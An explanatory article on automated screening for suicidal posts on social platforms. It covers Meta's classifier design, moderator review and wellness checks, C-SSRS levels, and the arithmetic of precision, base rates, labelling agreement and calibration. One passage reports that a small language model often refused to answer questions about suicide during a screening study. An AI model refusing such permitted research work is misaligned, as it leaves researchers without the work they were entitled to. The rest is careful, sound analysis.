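# Automated screening for suicidal posts on social platforms: what a flag tells a human moderator, and why it is not a diagnosis

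## What do platforms screen for, and who decides what happens next?

Suicide screening on social platforms is an automated search of posts for signs that the author may be thinking of ending their life. A program called a classifier gives each post a score, which is higher the more the post resembles earlier posts that people judged to be suicidal. If the score passes a threshold set by the company, the program flags the post and sends it to a moderator, who reads it and decides whether to offer the author help, alert someone else or do nothing.

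Platforms screen for suicidal content, meaning posts that express or discuss suicidal thoughts, plans or acts. Suicide risk is how likely a person is to attempt suicide or die by it within a stated time. A post can be a poor guide to that risk, because people also write about suicide in song lyrics, in grief and in jokes about exams, and some people in great danger write nothing at all.

Facebook, and later its parent company Meta, have described their process at some length since 2017. The outline below follows those descriptions, which are the company's own account of its work.

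### From friends' reports to machine detection

Facebook began working with suicide prevention experts in 2006, according to Meta's current information page, *Suicide prevention*. For about a decade, it relied on users to report posts that worried them. By June 2016, those reports went to a trained team that worked around the clock (Fortune, 2016). Automation had already been tried on Twitter, where an early app called Samaritans Radar monitored accounts and alerted an author's followers without the author's knowledge, according to Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch*.

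Facebook (2018) said it turned to automated screening because friends never report many posts that express suicidal thoughts, and report others too late. AFP's *Facebook trains artificial intelligence to spot suicidal signs* (2017) quoted the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that earlier reports might have prevented some suicides, including some that were livestreamed. Facebook's engineers first tried searching for keywords and phrases that experts associated with suicide. This worked badly because people use the same words in quite different contexts, so the team moved to a classifier that learns from examples.

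In March 2017, *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017) announced a limited test in the United States in which moderators would review posts that software had picked out, even if nobody had reported them. That November, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) announced an expansion to other countries, covering live video as well as posts. The expansion excluded the European Union because, AFP reported, privacy rules there restrict the use of data.

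Since then, screening has spread to things people never publish, such as searches and, most recently, conversations with chatbots. Instagram alerts parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens' suicide, self-harm searches* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the alerts also cover Facebook. *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, from the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), notes that many people now turn to chatbots when they are struggling, including in suicidal crisis. In May 2026, OpenAI began screening the ChatGPT conversations of users who had named a person to contact, and in July, Meta began alerting supervising parents about teenagers' conversations with its assistant, Meta AI.

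### One post, from publication to response

In an invented case, a woman named Dana writes on her Facebook timeline late on a Sunday night, "So tired of all of it. Everyone would manage fine without me." Within a few minutes, one friend comments "Dana, what's happening?" and another writes "ring me, any time".

Dana made the first decision when she published her post. The classifier then scores it automatically, without anyone making a decision about her in particular. It uses her words and, in the version Facebook described in 2018, also the comments, the hour and the day of the week. Suppose the score is 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. No employee has looked at the post yet, but the score already reflects human judgement, because Facebook trained its classifier on posts that friends and family had reported and on moderators' verdicts on those posts.

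The company chose the threshold before Dana wrote anything. If it is 0.75, her post scores high enough to be flagged. If it were 0.85, no moderator would have seen the post unless one of her friends reported it. A lower threshold catches more posts like Dana's but also sends moderators more jokes and lyrics to read, so whoever sets it decides how many posts the system can miss to keep the moderators' reading manageable.

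The flagged post then joins a queue with posts that friends have reported, and software sets the order in which moderators read them. Card (2018) explained in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that both kinds of post are then handled the same way. A trained member of Facebook's Community Operations team reads the post and judges whether its author is at risk.

If the moderator thinks Dana is joking or quoting, nothing happens. If the moderator thinks she may need support, Facebook shows her options the next time she opens the site, such as a prompt to write to a friend and a helpline number. Scientific American also listed the option of warning people in the user's network. The most serious cases go to a second review, where staff consider whether someone should go to her in person. The company may then contact emergency services and ask for a wellness check, a visit by police or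 other first responders to see whether a person is safe. Meta made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025.

Meta's stated standard for that last step is an imminent risk of harm, but its public descriptions do not explain how a moderator should recognise one from a post and a handful of comments. Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019) asked how Facebook could know whether calling the police is appropriate for a particular person, even one who really is suicidal, given that officers have sometimes arrived at such calls with guns drawn. If the police are called, the responders decide what to do on arrival, but if Dana only gets the helpline number, she decides whether to ring it.

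| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Dana posts | Dana |
| Score | The classifier computes 0.83 | Nobody, for this post |
| Threshold | 0.83 is above 0.75, so the post becomes a flag | The company, in advance |
| Queue | Software places the flag among others | The company, through its ordering rules |
| Review | A person reads the post and its comments | The moderator |
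| Response | Nothing, support options or a call to emergency services | The moderator, with a second review in serious cases |
| After the response | A visit, or an offer of help on a screen | The responders, or Dana |

Chatbot screening follows the same outline but divides the decisions differently. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user chooses another adult in advance as a contact, who has a week to accept the role. If the automated system then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decides only whether to send the notice. The contact learns the general reason for concern but sees none of the conversation.

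Meta's parent alerts give the reviewer less discretion. People check every flagged chat before an alert goes out, but Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) states that the parent gets the alert even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta accepts that some of these alerts will be false alarms. Its descriptions of the older alerts about repeated searches mention no human reviewer.

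### Ideation, plan and attempt

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in its *Definitions*, defines suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. Clinicians often also include a passive wish not to be alive, which is about the most anyone could infer from Dana's post. A person has a suicide plan when they have worked out at least some of the details of how to carry out the act. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal, potentially injurious act that a person directs at themselves with intent to die, even if no injury results.

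Suicidal thoughts are much more common than suicide plans or attempts. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adults Aged ≥18 Years* estimated that in the United States between 2015 and 2019, 4.0% to 4.8% of adults had suicidal thoughts in a given year, depending on the region, while 1.3% made a suicide plan and 0.6% made an attempt. Most people who have such thoughts in a given year do not make an attempt that year, so even a classifier that found every sincere expression of suicidal thought would mostly find people who were not about to act.

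The usual instrument for grading all this is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, which researchers at three American universities first designed for clinical trials. Its main validation study, *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), sets out five levels of ideation:

1. a wish to be dead
2. active but non-specific thoughts of suicide
3. thoughts that include a method
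4. some intent to act
5. intent together with a specific plan

The designers put behaviour on a separate scale because they did not want to treat thought and action as points on a single line. This scale covers preparations, actual attempts and attempts that stopped short. *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, distinguishes an interrupted attempt, which an outside circumstance stops, from an aborted one, which the person stops. Self-injury without any wish to die is a separate category.

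Many collections of posts for training classifiers use the C-SSRS levels as labels. The levels were originally assigned from a person's answers to questions. The form itself, *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Posner, Brent and colleagues, 2009), is intended for trained users and leaves the finding to the interviewer's judgement. A short version has two to six questions that anyone can ask, according to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, but it also requires a person to answer them. An interviewer could ask Dana whether she has wished she were dead, while a reader who assigns a level to her post has to guess her answer.

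### Removal, screening, triage and diagnosis

Platforms remove posts to control what other people see. Meta's *Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders* policy bans posts that encourage suicide, give instructions for it or mock its victims, along with graphic images of self-injury. Meta lets people admit to suicidal thoughts and post vague statements that might be suicidal, but it offers resources in response and may limit the audience to adults. Dana's post would therefore stay up. On live video, protecting viewers can conflict with getting help to the person at risk. When someone on a livestream says they intend to kill themselves, Meta follows expert advice and leaves the stream running as long as possible, because a friend or relative watching may call for help. It cuts the stream when the threat turns into an attempt, to protect viewers.

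Screening is a quick test of many people or posts to find the few that need a closer look. A positive result is only a reason to take that look. Triage then sorts cases by how soon each needs attention. In a clinical example, *Piloting a Peer Support Program* sorted patients by their answers to the short C-SSRS. Thoughts of a method, or suicidal behaviour more than three months earlier, meant moderate risk, while intent, a plan or more recent behaviour meant high risk. Platforms do something similar when software orders the queue, but the software doesn't have a person's answers to screening questions.

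A diagnosis is a clinician's conclusion about a person's condition after examining them. No step in Dana's case resembles this, and Facebook has never presented its system as a diagnostic tool. The engineer Dan Muriello told Card in 2018, "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis." In 2021 the company added a note to its older articles saying that its algorithms are not intended to diagnose or treat any condition.

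In practice, the first three tasks overlap. Meta asks the same moderator to check a post for both imminent risk and rule violations, so a content reviewer also decides whether the person who posted it needs the police.

### How to count right and wrong flags

Four terms describe how well a classifier performs, and they are easiest to understand from a table of invented counts. Suppose a platform screens 10,000 posts, and careful readers have established that 100 of them express suicidal thoughts.

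| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly suicidal posts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other posts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All posts | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of screened posts that are truly suicidal, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of truly suicidal posts that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-suicidal posts that it does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly suicidal, here 90 of 585, or about 15%.

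Of these, precision matters most to a moderator's daily work, because it is the chance that the next flag in the queue is correct. It can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are both high, because a small error rate across the 9,900 ordinary posts can still produce many false flags.

Clinical papers use the same words to describe results for people rather than posts. In the C-SSRS study, sensitivity is the probability that the scale identifies a person who has had a suicidal event, as determined by a specialist's interview or an expert panel. A classifier's sensitivity is usually measured against other readers' opinions of the same posts. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags nine in ten of the posts those readers called suicidal, which does not mean it finds nine in ten suicidal people.

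## How does a classifier turn a post into a score?

The classifier calculated Dana's score of 0.83 from her words, her friends' comments and a few facts about the post. Facebook published the most detailed account of such a calculation in 2018 and has since warned that it may be out of date. The account is still useful as history, because later classifiers that learn from examples also compare new posts with old ones that people have sorted.

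### Facebook's 2018 system

Facebook's first text classifier cut posts into chunks of varying length and counted how often each chunk appeared in the positive examples (posts that expressed suicidal thoughts) and in the negative ones. It gave a positive weight to chunks that were much more common in the positive examples and a negative weight to chunks that were much more common in the negative ones. To score a new post, it combined the weights of the chunks in that post.

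The table applies this method, with invented weights, to Dana's post and to a student's joke: "So tired of this essay, my group would manage fine without me lol."

| Chunk | Weight | Dana's post | Student's joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so tired of" | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| "without me" | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| "manage fine" | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| "essay" | −0.8 | absent | −0.8 |
| "lol" | −0.9 | absent | −0.9 |
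| Total | | +1.5 | −0.2 |

A keyword search for "without me" would have caught both posts. The weights separate them, because many weak signals add up.

Each weight belongs to one exact chunk, so if Dana had written "worn out" instead of "tired", the examples containing "tired" would not have helped score her post. Facebook therefore added neural classifiers built on its DeepText system, which represents words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. The same technique can link words across languages, so plentiful examples in one language can improve the scoring of posts in another that has few. Facebook also kept the older classifier because the two kinds worked best together.

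Other classifiers scored the comments. A friend who writes "Are you OK?" is probably taking the post seriously, and friends know things about the author that aren't in the post. Some comments also indicated urgency. Posts that moderators had judged to involve imminent danger tended to attract comments like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew comments like "Call anytime". People rarely ask where someone is unless they think somebody may need to get there soon. Facebook trained a separate classifier on individual comments from posts that had gone to a second review for possible in-person help. The comment from Dana's friend, "ring me, any time", looks like the less urgent kind.

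A post may have dozens of comments, so Facebook summarised their scores using several measures, including the highest score, the mean and the median. If 19 comments score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, the mean is only about 0.09, but the highest score still shows that one person is alarmed.

Facebook called friends' reports and comments its strongest signal, so the system had the least evidence when a post's author had no friends online, or no friends at all.

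The last stage was a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the comment score exceeds 0.6 or whether the author posted on their own timeline. The forest's inputs were the text scores, the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post. According to Card, experts had told Facebook that the early hours and Sundays can be common times for suicidal thoughts. If five trees gave Dana's post 0.90, 0.75, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.85, the forest would average them to get her score of 0.83. In Facebook's best version, text accounted for 80% of the total importance of the inputs, and other inputs, such as the number of reactions, made up the rest.

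The choice of negative examples mattered as much as any of these techniques. Facebook had relatively few positive examples and an almost unlimited supply of negative ones, since nearly every post is about something other than suicide. But a classifier trained to tell suicidal posts from holiday photos and football scores may learn only to flag the word "die". Card said the breakthrough came when the team realised it had a smaller, better set of negatives in the posts that friends had reported as possibly suicidal and moderators had then cleared. Many of these were jokes about homework that used much the same words as the sincere posts, so the classifier had to learn other differences between the two groups.

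Later research on a Dutch help forum for adolescents gives an idea of how much harder such posts are to classify. In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 569 posts whose writers disclosed suicidal thoughts or behaviour and 1,438 whose writers did not. Of the second group, 138 still had tags such as "suicide". The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96 overall and 0.88 on these hard cases.

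### What Meta discloses now

Meta now publishes much less about its methods. Its current information page mentions "pattern-recognition signals, such as phrases and comments of concern" but gives no model, threshold or accuracy figure. For teenagers' chats with its assistant, Meta refers to "a dedicated AI system" and to signals it developed with experts, but gives no technical detail.

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement in the next few years, though people would still play a key role in decisions such as reports to law enforcement. Its examples were scams, impersonation, hijacked accounts and sexual solicitation, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything like the 2018 design still scores posts like Dana's.

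### Moderation services and prompted language models

Instead of building its own classifier, a platform can send posts to another company's moderation service, which returns a score for each of several kinds of harmful content. OpenAI's service has 13 categories, three of which cover self-harm (one general, one for intent and one for instructions). According to *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), the service flags a text if any category's score exceeds an internal threshold. A platform can use this flag and accept OpenAI's threshold, or apply its own threshold to the scores.

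In its own tests, OpenAI scored the service on a measure that summarises precision across all thresholds, where a perfect classifier would score 1. The service scored 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions.

These services detect categories of content that their makers define, and the definitions may not fit what a suicide prevention team wants to find. Microsoft, for instance, defines self-harm as language about physical actions intended to injure one's body or kill oneself. Dana mentions no physical action, so a strict reading of that definition would exclude her post.

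The services also flag posts at different rates. *FigSIM* (2026) ran three of them on the same collection of memes about suicide. Among memes that expressed suicidal ideation, Microsoft's service flagged 62% for self-harm, OpenAI's 48% and Meta's Llama Guard 39%. The collection has no labels for harmfulness, so the comparison cannot show which service was right, but a platform that changed supplier would change which posts its moderators see. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) has since compared such services with a psychiatrist's ratings.

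The other new method is to give a large language model written criteria and ask it to grade each post. These instructions, called a prompt, replace training examples. Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, tested this on 1,200 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people write about their suicidal thoughts and support each other. They gave the model six questions based on the C-SSRS and asked it to assign each post a level from 0 (unrelated to suicide) to 6, with reasons. Psychologists and trained C-SSRS assessors had already labelled the posts.

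The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, assigned the same level as the human readers to 73% of posts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them on 60%, and an older type of classifier trained on labelled examples matched them on 56%. These language models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

The pattern of errors may be more lasting. Most wrong answers were only one level off, but models often confused suicidal thoughts that include a method with those that include some intent to act. Clinics that use the short C-SSRS draw the line between moderate and high risk between those two levels. Some models also rated emotional posts as showing low levels of suicidal ideation when readers judged them unrelated to suicide.

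The test was also easier than a platform's task in one respect, because every post came from a forum about suicide. Patil and colleagues limited the test to posts of fewer than 128 words by people who had posted only once in the period.

The wording of the prompt can change the results a lot. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 three prompts for the same yes-or-no task, asking it to be highly sensitive, sceptical or balanced like an expert. Half the posts came from r/SuicideWatch and half from a forum for teenagers. With the expert prompt, GPT-5 found 85% of the posts from the suicide forum. With the sensitive prompt, it found nearly all of them, but its F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. That implies a precision of about 55%, compared with the 50% that flagging every post would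 have achieved.

The expert prompt detected 52% of 1,605 artificial posts that hinted at suicide without naming it, and the sensitive prompt detected 99%. A prompt, like a threshold, therefore affects how many posts are flagged. Changing a sentence in it may change how many people come to a moderator's attention, even if every numerical setting stays the same.

Training on labelled examples can still make a large difference. When Blum and colleagues gave Meta's small language model LLaMA-3-8B only a prompt, its sensitivity was at best 34%, partly because it often refused to answer questions about suicide. After they trained it on the forum's labelled posts, its sensitivity was 91%. Adding the C-SSRS criteria to the prompt made almost no difference.

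### Where the labels come from

A classifier trained on examples can only learn what people have labeled suicidal. At Facebook, moderators labeled posts by applying company policy, which Meta still writes in terms such as "vague, potentially suicidal statements". Each label therefore records a moderator's decision about whether a post fit the policy.

A change in how a company trains its reviewers can therefore change the measured results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) give an example from another policy area. The share of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in training and workflow that affected how reviewers label samples.

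Researchers outside the companies rarely have moderators' decisions, so they get labels elsewhere. The easiest method is to skip hand labelling and treat every post from a suicide forum as positive and every post from another forum as negative. Song and colleagues did this with r/SuicideWatch and a forum for teenagers. The resulting dataset is huge, but some posts on r/SuicideWatch offer comfort to others, and some teenagers on the other forum are presumably suicidal. A classifier can also score well by recognising how each forum's members write.

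Other teams have used crowd workers, who label posts online for small payments. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, Tao and Zhou, 2025) lists two widely available Reddit collections, covering 934 and 621 users, that relied mainly on crowd workers. Others recruit and train a few readers. A computer science faculty member and four undergraduates in the same subject labeled one of the newer datasets, from *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (Yang, Leonard and colleagues, 2025), using written criteria that psychology experts had validated.

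To show that their labels are more than one person's opinion, researchers usually report a statistic called kappa, which measures how far readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers label 100 posts, each calls 20 of them suicidal, and they agree on 84 posts. If each had assigned the 20 suicidal labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two readers, and Fleiss's kappa allows more.

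| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labelled posts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues (Reddit posts) | Nobody; the forum decided | 231,998 | None |
| Yang and colleagues | One computer science faculty member, four undergraduates | 2,499 | 0.56 |
| Blum and colleagues | Two annotators, then one of them alone | 707 | 0.66, on 100 posts |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three annotators with knowledge of psychology | 14,613 | 0.72, on 4,384 posts |
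| Patil and colleagues | Psychologists and two trained C-SSRS assessors | 1,200 | 0.82 |

Agreement is higher in the rows where the readers had more relevant training, but the comparison is loose because the teams used different posts and different numbers of categories. Zheng and colleagues also told annotators to set doubtful posts aside for joint discussion, which may have raised their figure. Most posts in their dataset and in that of Blum and colleagues had only one annotator, so kappa does not cover them. Kappa also measures only agreement, so five people who share a misunderstanding can reach a high value.

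The definitions vary too. Yang and colleagues put any post without an explicit expression about suicide into their lowest category, which would include Dana's post. Song and colleagues use a sentence much like hers as an example of implicit suicidal ideation. Classifiers trained on these two definitions could give her post opposite results, and each would be correct by its own labels.

### When a classifier learns from the moderators it guides

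Facebook trained its classifier on moderators' decisions and then used it to choose posts for moderators to read. This is useful because the classifier learns the standard that moderators apply, but it can also make their mistakes hard to notice.

Suppose moderators routinely clear posts like Dana's because the author never mentions death. Of 100 such posts, 30 sincerely express suicidal thoughts, but all 100 enter the training data as negatives. When the classifier is retrained, it gives "without me" less weight, and the scores of similar posts drop from about 0.8 to 0.6, below the threshold of 0.75. Moderators no longer see these posts, so they can't correct the earlier decisions. If the company then tests the classifier against those decisions, the 30 missed posts count as correct results.

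Friends' reports can interrupt this loop by bringing posts to moderators whatever their score, but only for authors whose friends notice and report their posts. A company can also interrupt it by having people read a random sample of unflagged posts. Blum and colleagues did a similar check on their negative examples, which they had chosen because they lacked certain tags and phrases. They read 200 of them and found one that disclosed suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

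As software takes over more of the reviewing, classifiers may learn more from earlier models' decisions. In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI tools already handled half of Meta's content review tasks, and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. Those figures cover all kinds of content, and Meta has not said how they apply to suicide. When a model makes the decision and a later model learns from it, the label no longer records any person's reading of the post.

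Claims about accuracy also depend on someone first deciding what the right answers are. For example, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A score between 0 and 1 may be only the result of a formula, not a reliable probability. The classifier built by Yang and colleagues, for example, ends with a function called softmax, which turns a model's raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, even if the model is very inaccurate.

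A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often posts turn out to be positive when people check them. For example, about 90% of posts that score 0.9 should be positive. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated because suicidal posts are rare, and developers often even out the numbers in the training data so that the classifier has enough examples to learn from. Blum and colleagues did this for a second model, which predicted whether forum users would later write a suicidal post. Fewer than 4% of users did, but the model worked best when trained on equal numbers of users who did and did not. On the real mix, only about 10% of the users it picked out went on to write such a post.

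Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of suicidal and other posts, so that of 100 posts scoring 0.9, 90 are suicidal and 10 are not. On the platform, 1% of posts are suicidal, so there are 99 other posts for every suicidal one. For every 90 suicidal posts that score 0.9, 10 × 99 = 990 other posts will get the same score. The chance that a post scoring 0.9 is suicidal is then 90 in 1,080, or about 8%, assuming the posts are otherwise similar to those in the even mix.

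A company can check what a score of 0.9 means by sampling, say, 600 posts that score about 0.9 and asking careful readers to label them without seeing the score. If the readers find 50 suicidal posts, about 8% of posts with that score are suicidal, and the company can show moderators that figure instead. The classifier may still rank posts well. If 8% of posts scoring 0.9 are suicidal and 4% of posts scoring 0.8 are, a post with the higher score is still more likely to be suicidal.

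Even the corrected figure is only the chance that careful readers would call the post suicidal. To learn how likely the user who wrote it is to attempt suicide in the next month, the company would have to compare scores with what later happened to users, which none of the evaluations above did.

OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's confidence that a text violates the company's policy. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes documentation warning users not to interpret the scores as probabilities, while *OpenAI Moderation*, a guide from the software company Mozilla.ai, describes the newer model's scores as calibrated. Even if the guide is right, a score of 0.9 for self-harm intent describes how likely the text is to fit that category, not the writer's risk of suicide. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that rules based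 on its scores may need recalibration. A platform that kept its threshold at 0.75 could send moderators a quite different selection of posts after an upgrade.

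## How many flagged posts really express suicidal thoughts?

If a platform screens ordinary posts, probably only a minority of the flagged ones express suicidal thoughts, because so few ordinary posts do. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends as much on how rare suicidal posts are as on how good the classifier is.

A short calculation gives the precision for any base rate. If a share *b* of posts is suicidal and the classifier has sensitivity *s*, then *s* × *b* of all posts are both suicidal and flagged. The other 1 − *b* are not suicidal, and a classifier with specificity *c* wrongly flags 1 − *c* of them. So:

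precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*))

A classifier's precision depends on how common true cases are in the data it screens. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured this effect in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, using an example from finance. They used a program that looked for economic announcements by spotting sudden moves in stock-market futures, and they checked its results against official calendars. On two sets of dates where most candidates had an announcement, precision averaged 95.5%. On a third set, where only about one in ten did, it was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7% from that set's base rate.

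### The RallyPoint study

*Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (Zuromski, Low and colleagues, 2024) contains the counts needed to do the same calculation for suicidal posts. The study started with about 5.3 million public posts from 2013 to 2020 on RallyPoint, a social network for American military personnel and veterans.

A random few thousand of these would have contained very few suicidal posts, so the team used software rules to search for words such as "die" and "hopeless", and prioritised the posts that looked most likely to be suicidal. Readers then labelled about 8,000 posts, counting a post as suicidal only if the author explicitly mentioned their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, current or past.

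The best classifier used the text along with details such as post type and how active the author was on the site. The team tested it on 1,279 real posts, of which 110, or roughly one in twelve, were suicidal.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal posts | 94 | 16 | 110 |
| Other posts | 52 | 1,117 | 1,169 |
| All posts | 146 | 1,133 | 1,279 |

Sensitivity was therefore 94 in 110, or 0.85, and specificity was 1,117 in 1,169, or 0.96. Precision was 94 in 146, or 0.64, so nearly two in three flags were correct.

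### The same classifier when suicidal posts are rarer

Few platforms have one suicidal post in every twelve. The next table lowers the base rate but keeps sensitivity at 0.85 and specificity at 0.96.

| Base rate | Suicidal posts found, per million posts | False flags, per million posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,500 | 39,600 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 850 | 39,960 | 2% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 425 | 39,980 | 1% |

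The number of false flags hardly changes, because almost all the posts in every row are non-suicidal. Precision falls because there are fewer suicidal posts to find.

The last row matches one of the few base rates a company has measured in live use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The rate on a social network could be quite different, because people may tell a chatbot things they would never post publicly. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

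High precision is possible in other kinds of moderation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its rule enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Those are averages for enforcement in general, so they are little help in estimating how many suicide flags are correct.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a million posts include 1,000 that express suicidal thoughts, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 flags 850 of them. To reach a precision of 50%, it can wrongly flag at most 850 of the other 999,000 posts, which requires a specificity of about 99.91%. The RallyPoint classifier would have to cut its rate of false flags from 4% to less than 0.1%.

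### Why the projection may be too bleak

These figures assume that the classifier would wrongly flag 4% of ordinary posts, which the test did not measure. The software rules favoured posts with certain words, so many of the non-suicidal posts in the study were about mental health and hard to tell from suicidal ones. RallyPoint's members also write about deployments and finding civilian jobs, and a classifier should rarely mistake those posts for suicidal ones.

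Suppose that 50,000 of a million posts are non-suicidal but as hard to classify as those in the test, and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of them, or 2,000. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other 949,000 non-suicidal posts, that adds about 950 false flags. With 850 true flags, precision would be about 22% rather than 2%.

The rate of false flags can depend heavily on which posts are used for testing. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a different system had a rate of about 23% on posts from mental health forums, including ones for depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, and a much lower rate on a general collection of safety test cases. Some of the flags on forum posts may have been correct, since the test treated all of those posts as safe.

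The RallyPoint sensitivity, on the other hand, may be overestimated. A suicidal post with none of the expected words was less likely to reach the readers, and a post they never labelled could not count as a miss.

Many published results have similar problems. In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of classifiers that used psychological information. They judged the risk of bias to be high in 13 studies and unclear in the other five. Some of the best results came from samples with far more suicidal content than a platform would see. One model, ECHO-Net, had a precision of 98.8% and a sensitivity of 99.3% on a collection that was about half suicidal. Those figures imply a specificity of about 98.8%. At that specificity and sensitivity, if 1 in 1,000 posts were suicidal, only about 8% of flagged posts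 would be.

Measuring how many flagged posts really express suicidal thoughts on a particular platform requires a random sample of its live posts, because only that sample has the platform's own base rate and mix of easy and hard posts. Krishnan and colleagues used 516 posts that all came from a suicide forum and over-represented some levels of severity. They warn against using this sample to predict the number of alerts or the precision in live use.

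If careful readers label 400 randomly chosen flags, the measured precision will usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. Measuring how many suicidal posts the classifier misses takes far more work. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the basic method, which is to read a random sample of unflagged posts, work out what share the classifier should have flagged, and multiply that share by the total number of unflagged posts.

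Missed posts are hard to count because they are so rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 misses 150 suicidal posts per million, which is about one in every 6,400 unflagged posts. To estimate that rate to within 20%, readers would need to find about 96 missed posts, which means reading more than 600,000 unflagged ones. If they read only 200 unflagged posts and found one that was suicidal, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36.

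A company would also have to repeat the exercise. Zuromski and colleagues expect their classifier to need regular updates and new tests because a site's users and the way they write change.

### What classifiers get wrong

Most false flags come from posts that share words or themes with suicidal ones. These examples are invented.

| Kind of post | Example | Does the author express suicidal thoughts? |
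|---|---|---|
| Joke | "Two exams on Monday. Kill me now." | No |
| Song lyric | "Let the dark come and carry me home" | Probably not, but people also choose lyrics that fit their mood |
| Grief | "Two years since my brother took his own life. I miss him every day." | No |
| Risk factors | "The depression is back and I've stopped sleeping." | Not explicitly |
| Past attempt | "I tried to end my life at 17. I'm 40 now." | In the past |
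| Recovery | "Last year I didn't want to be here. Today I qualified as a nurse." | In the past |
| Veiled post | "I've found good homes for both cats. Nobody needs to worry now." | Possibly |

Zuromski and colleagues read 16 of their 52 false flags. All 16 described risk factors such as depression, trauma and substance use, or contained words related to suicide, for instance in accounts of bullies telling someone to kill themselves. None explicitly described the writer's own suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

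Whether a flag on a post about a past suicide attempt is false depends on how the label is defined. The RallyPoint readers gave the same label to a suicide attempt in someone's youth and to suicidal thoughts that day. A moderator looking for people who are suicidal now would count some of the 94 correct flags as false, so precision for that purpose would be below 0.64.

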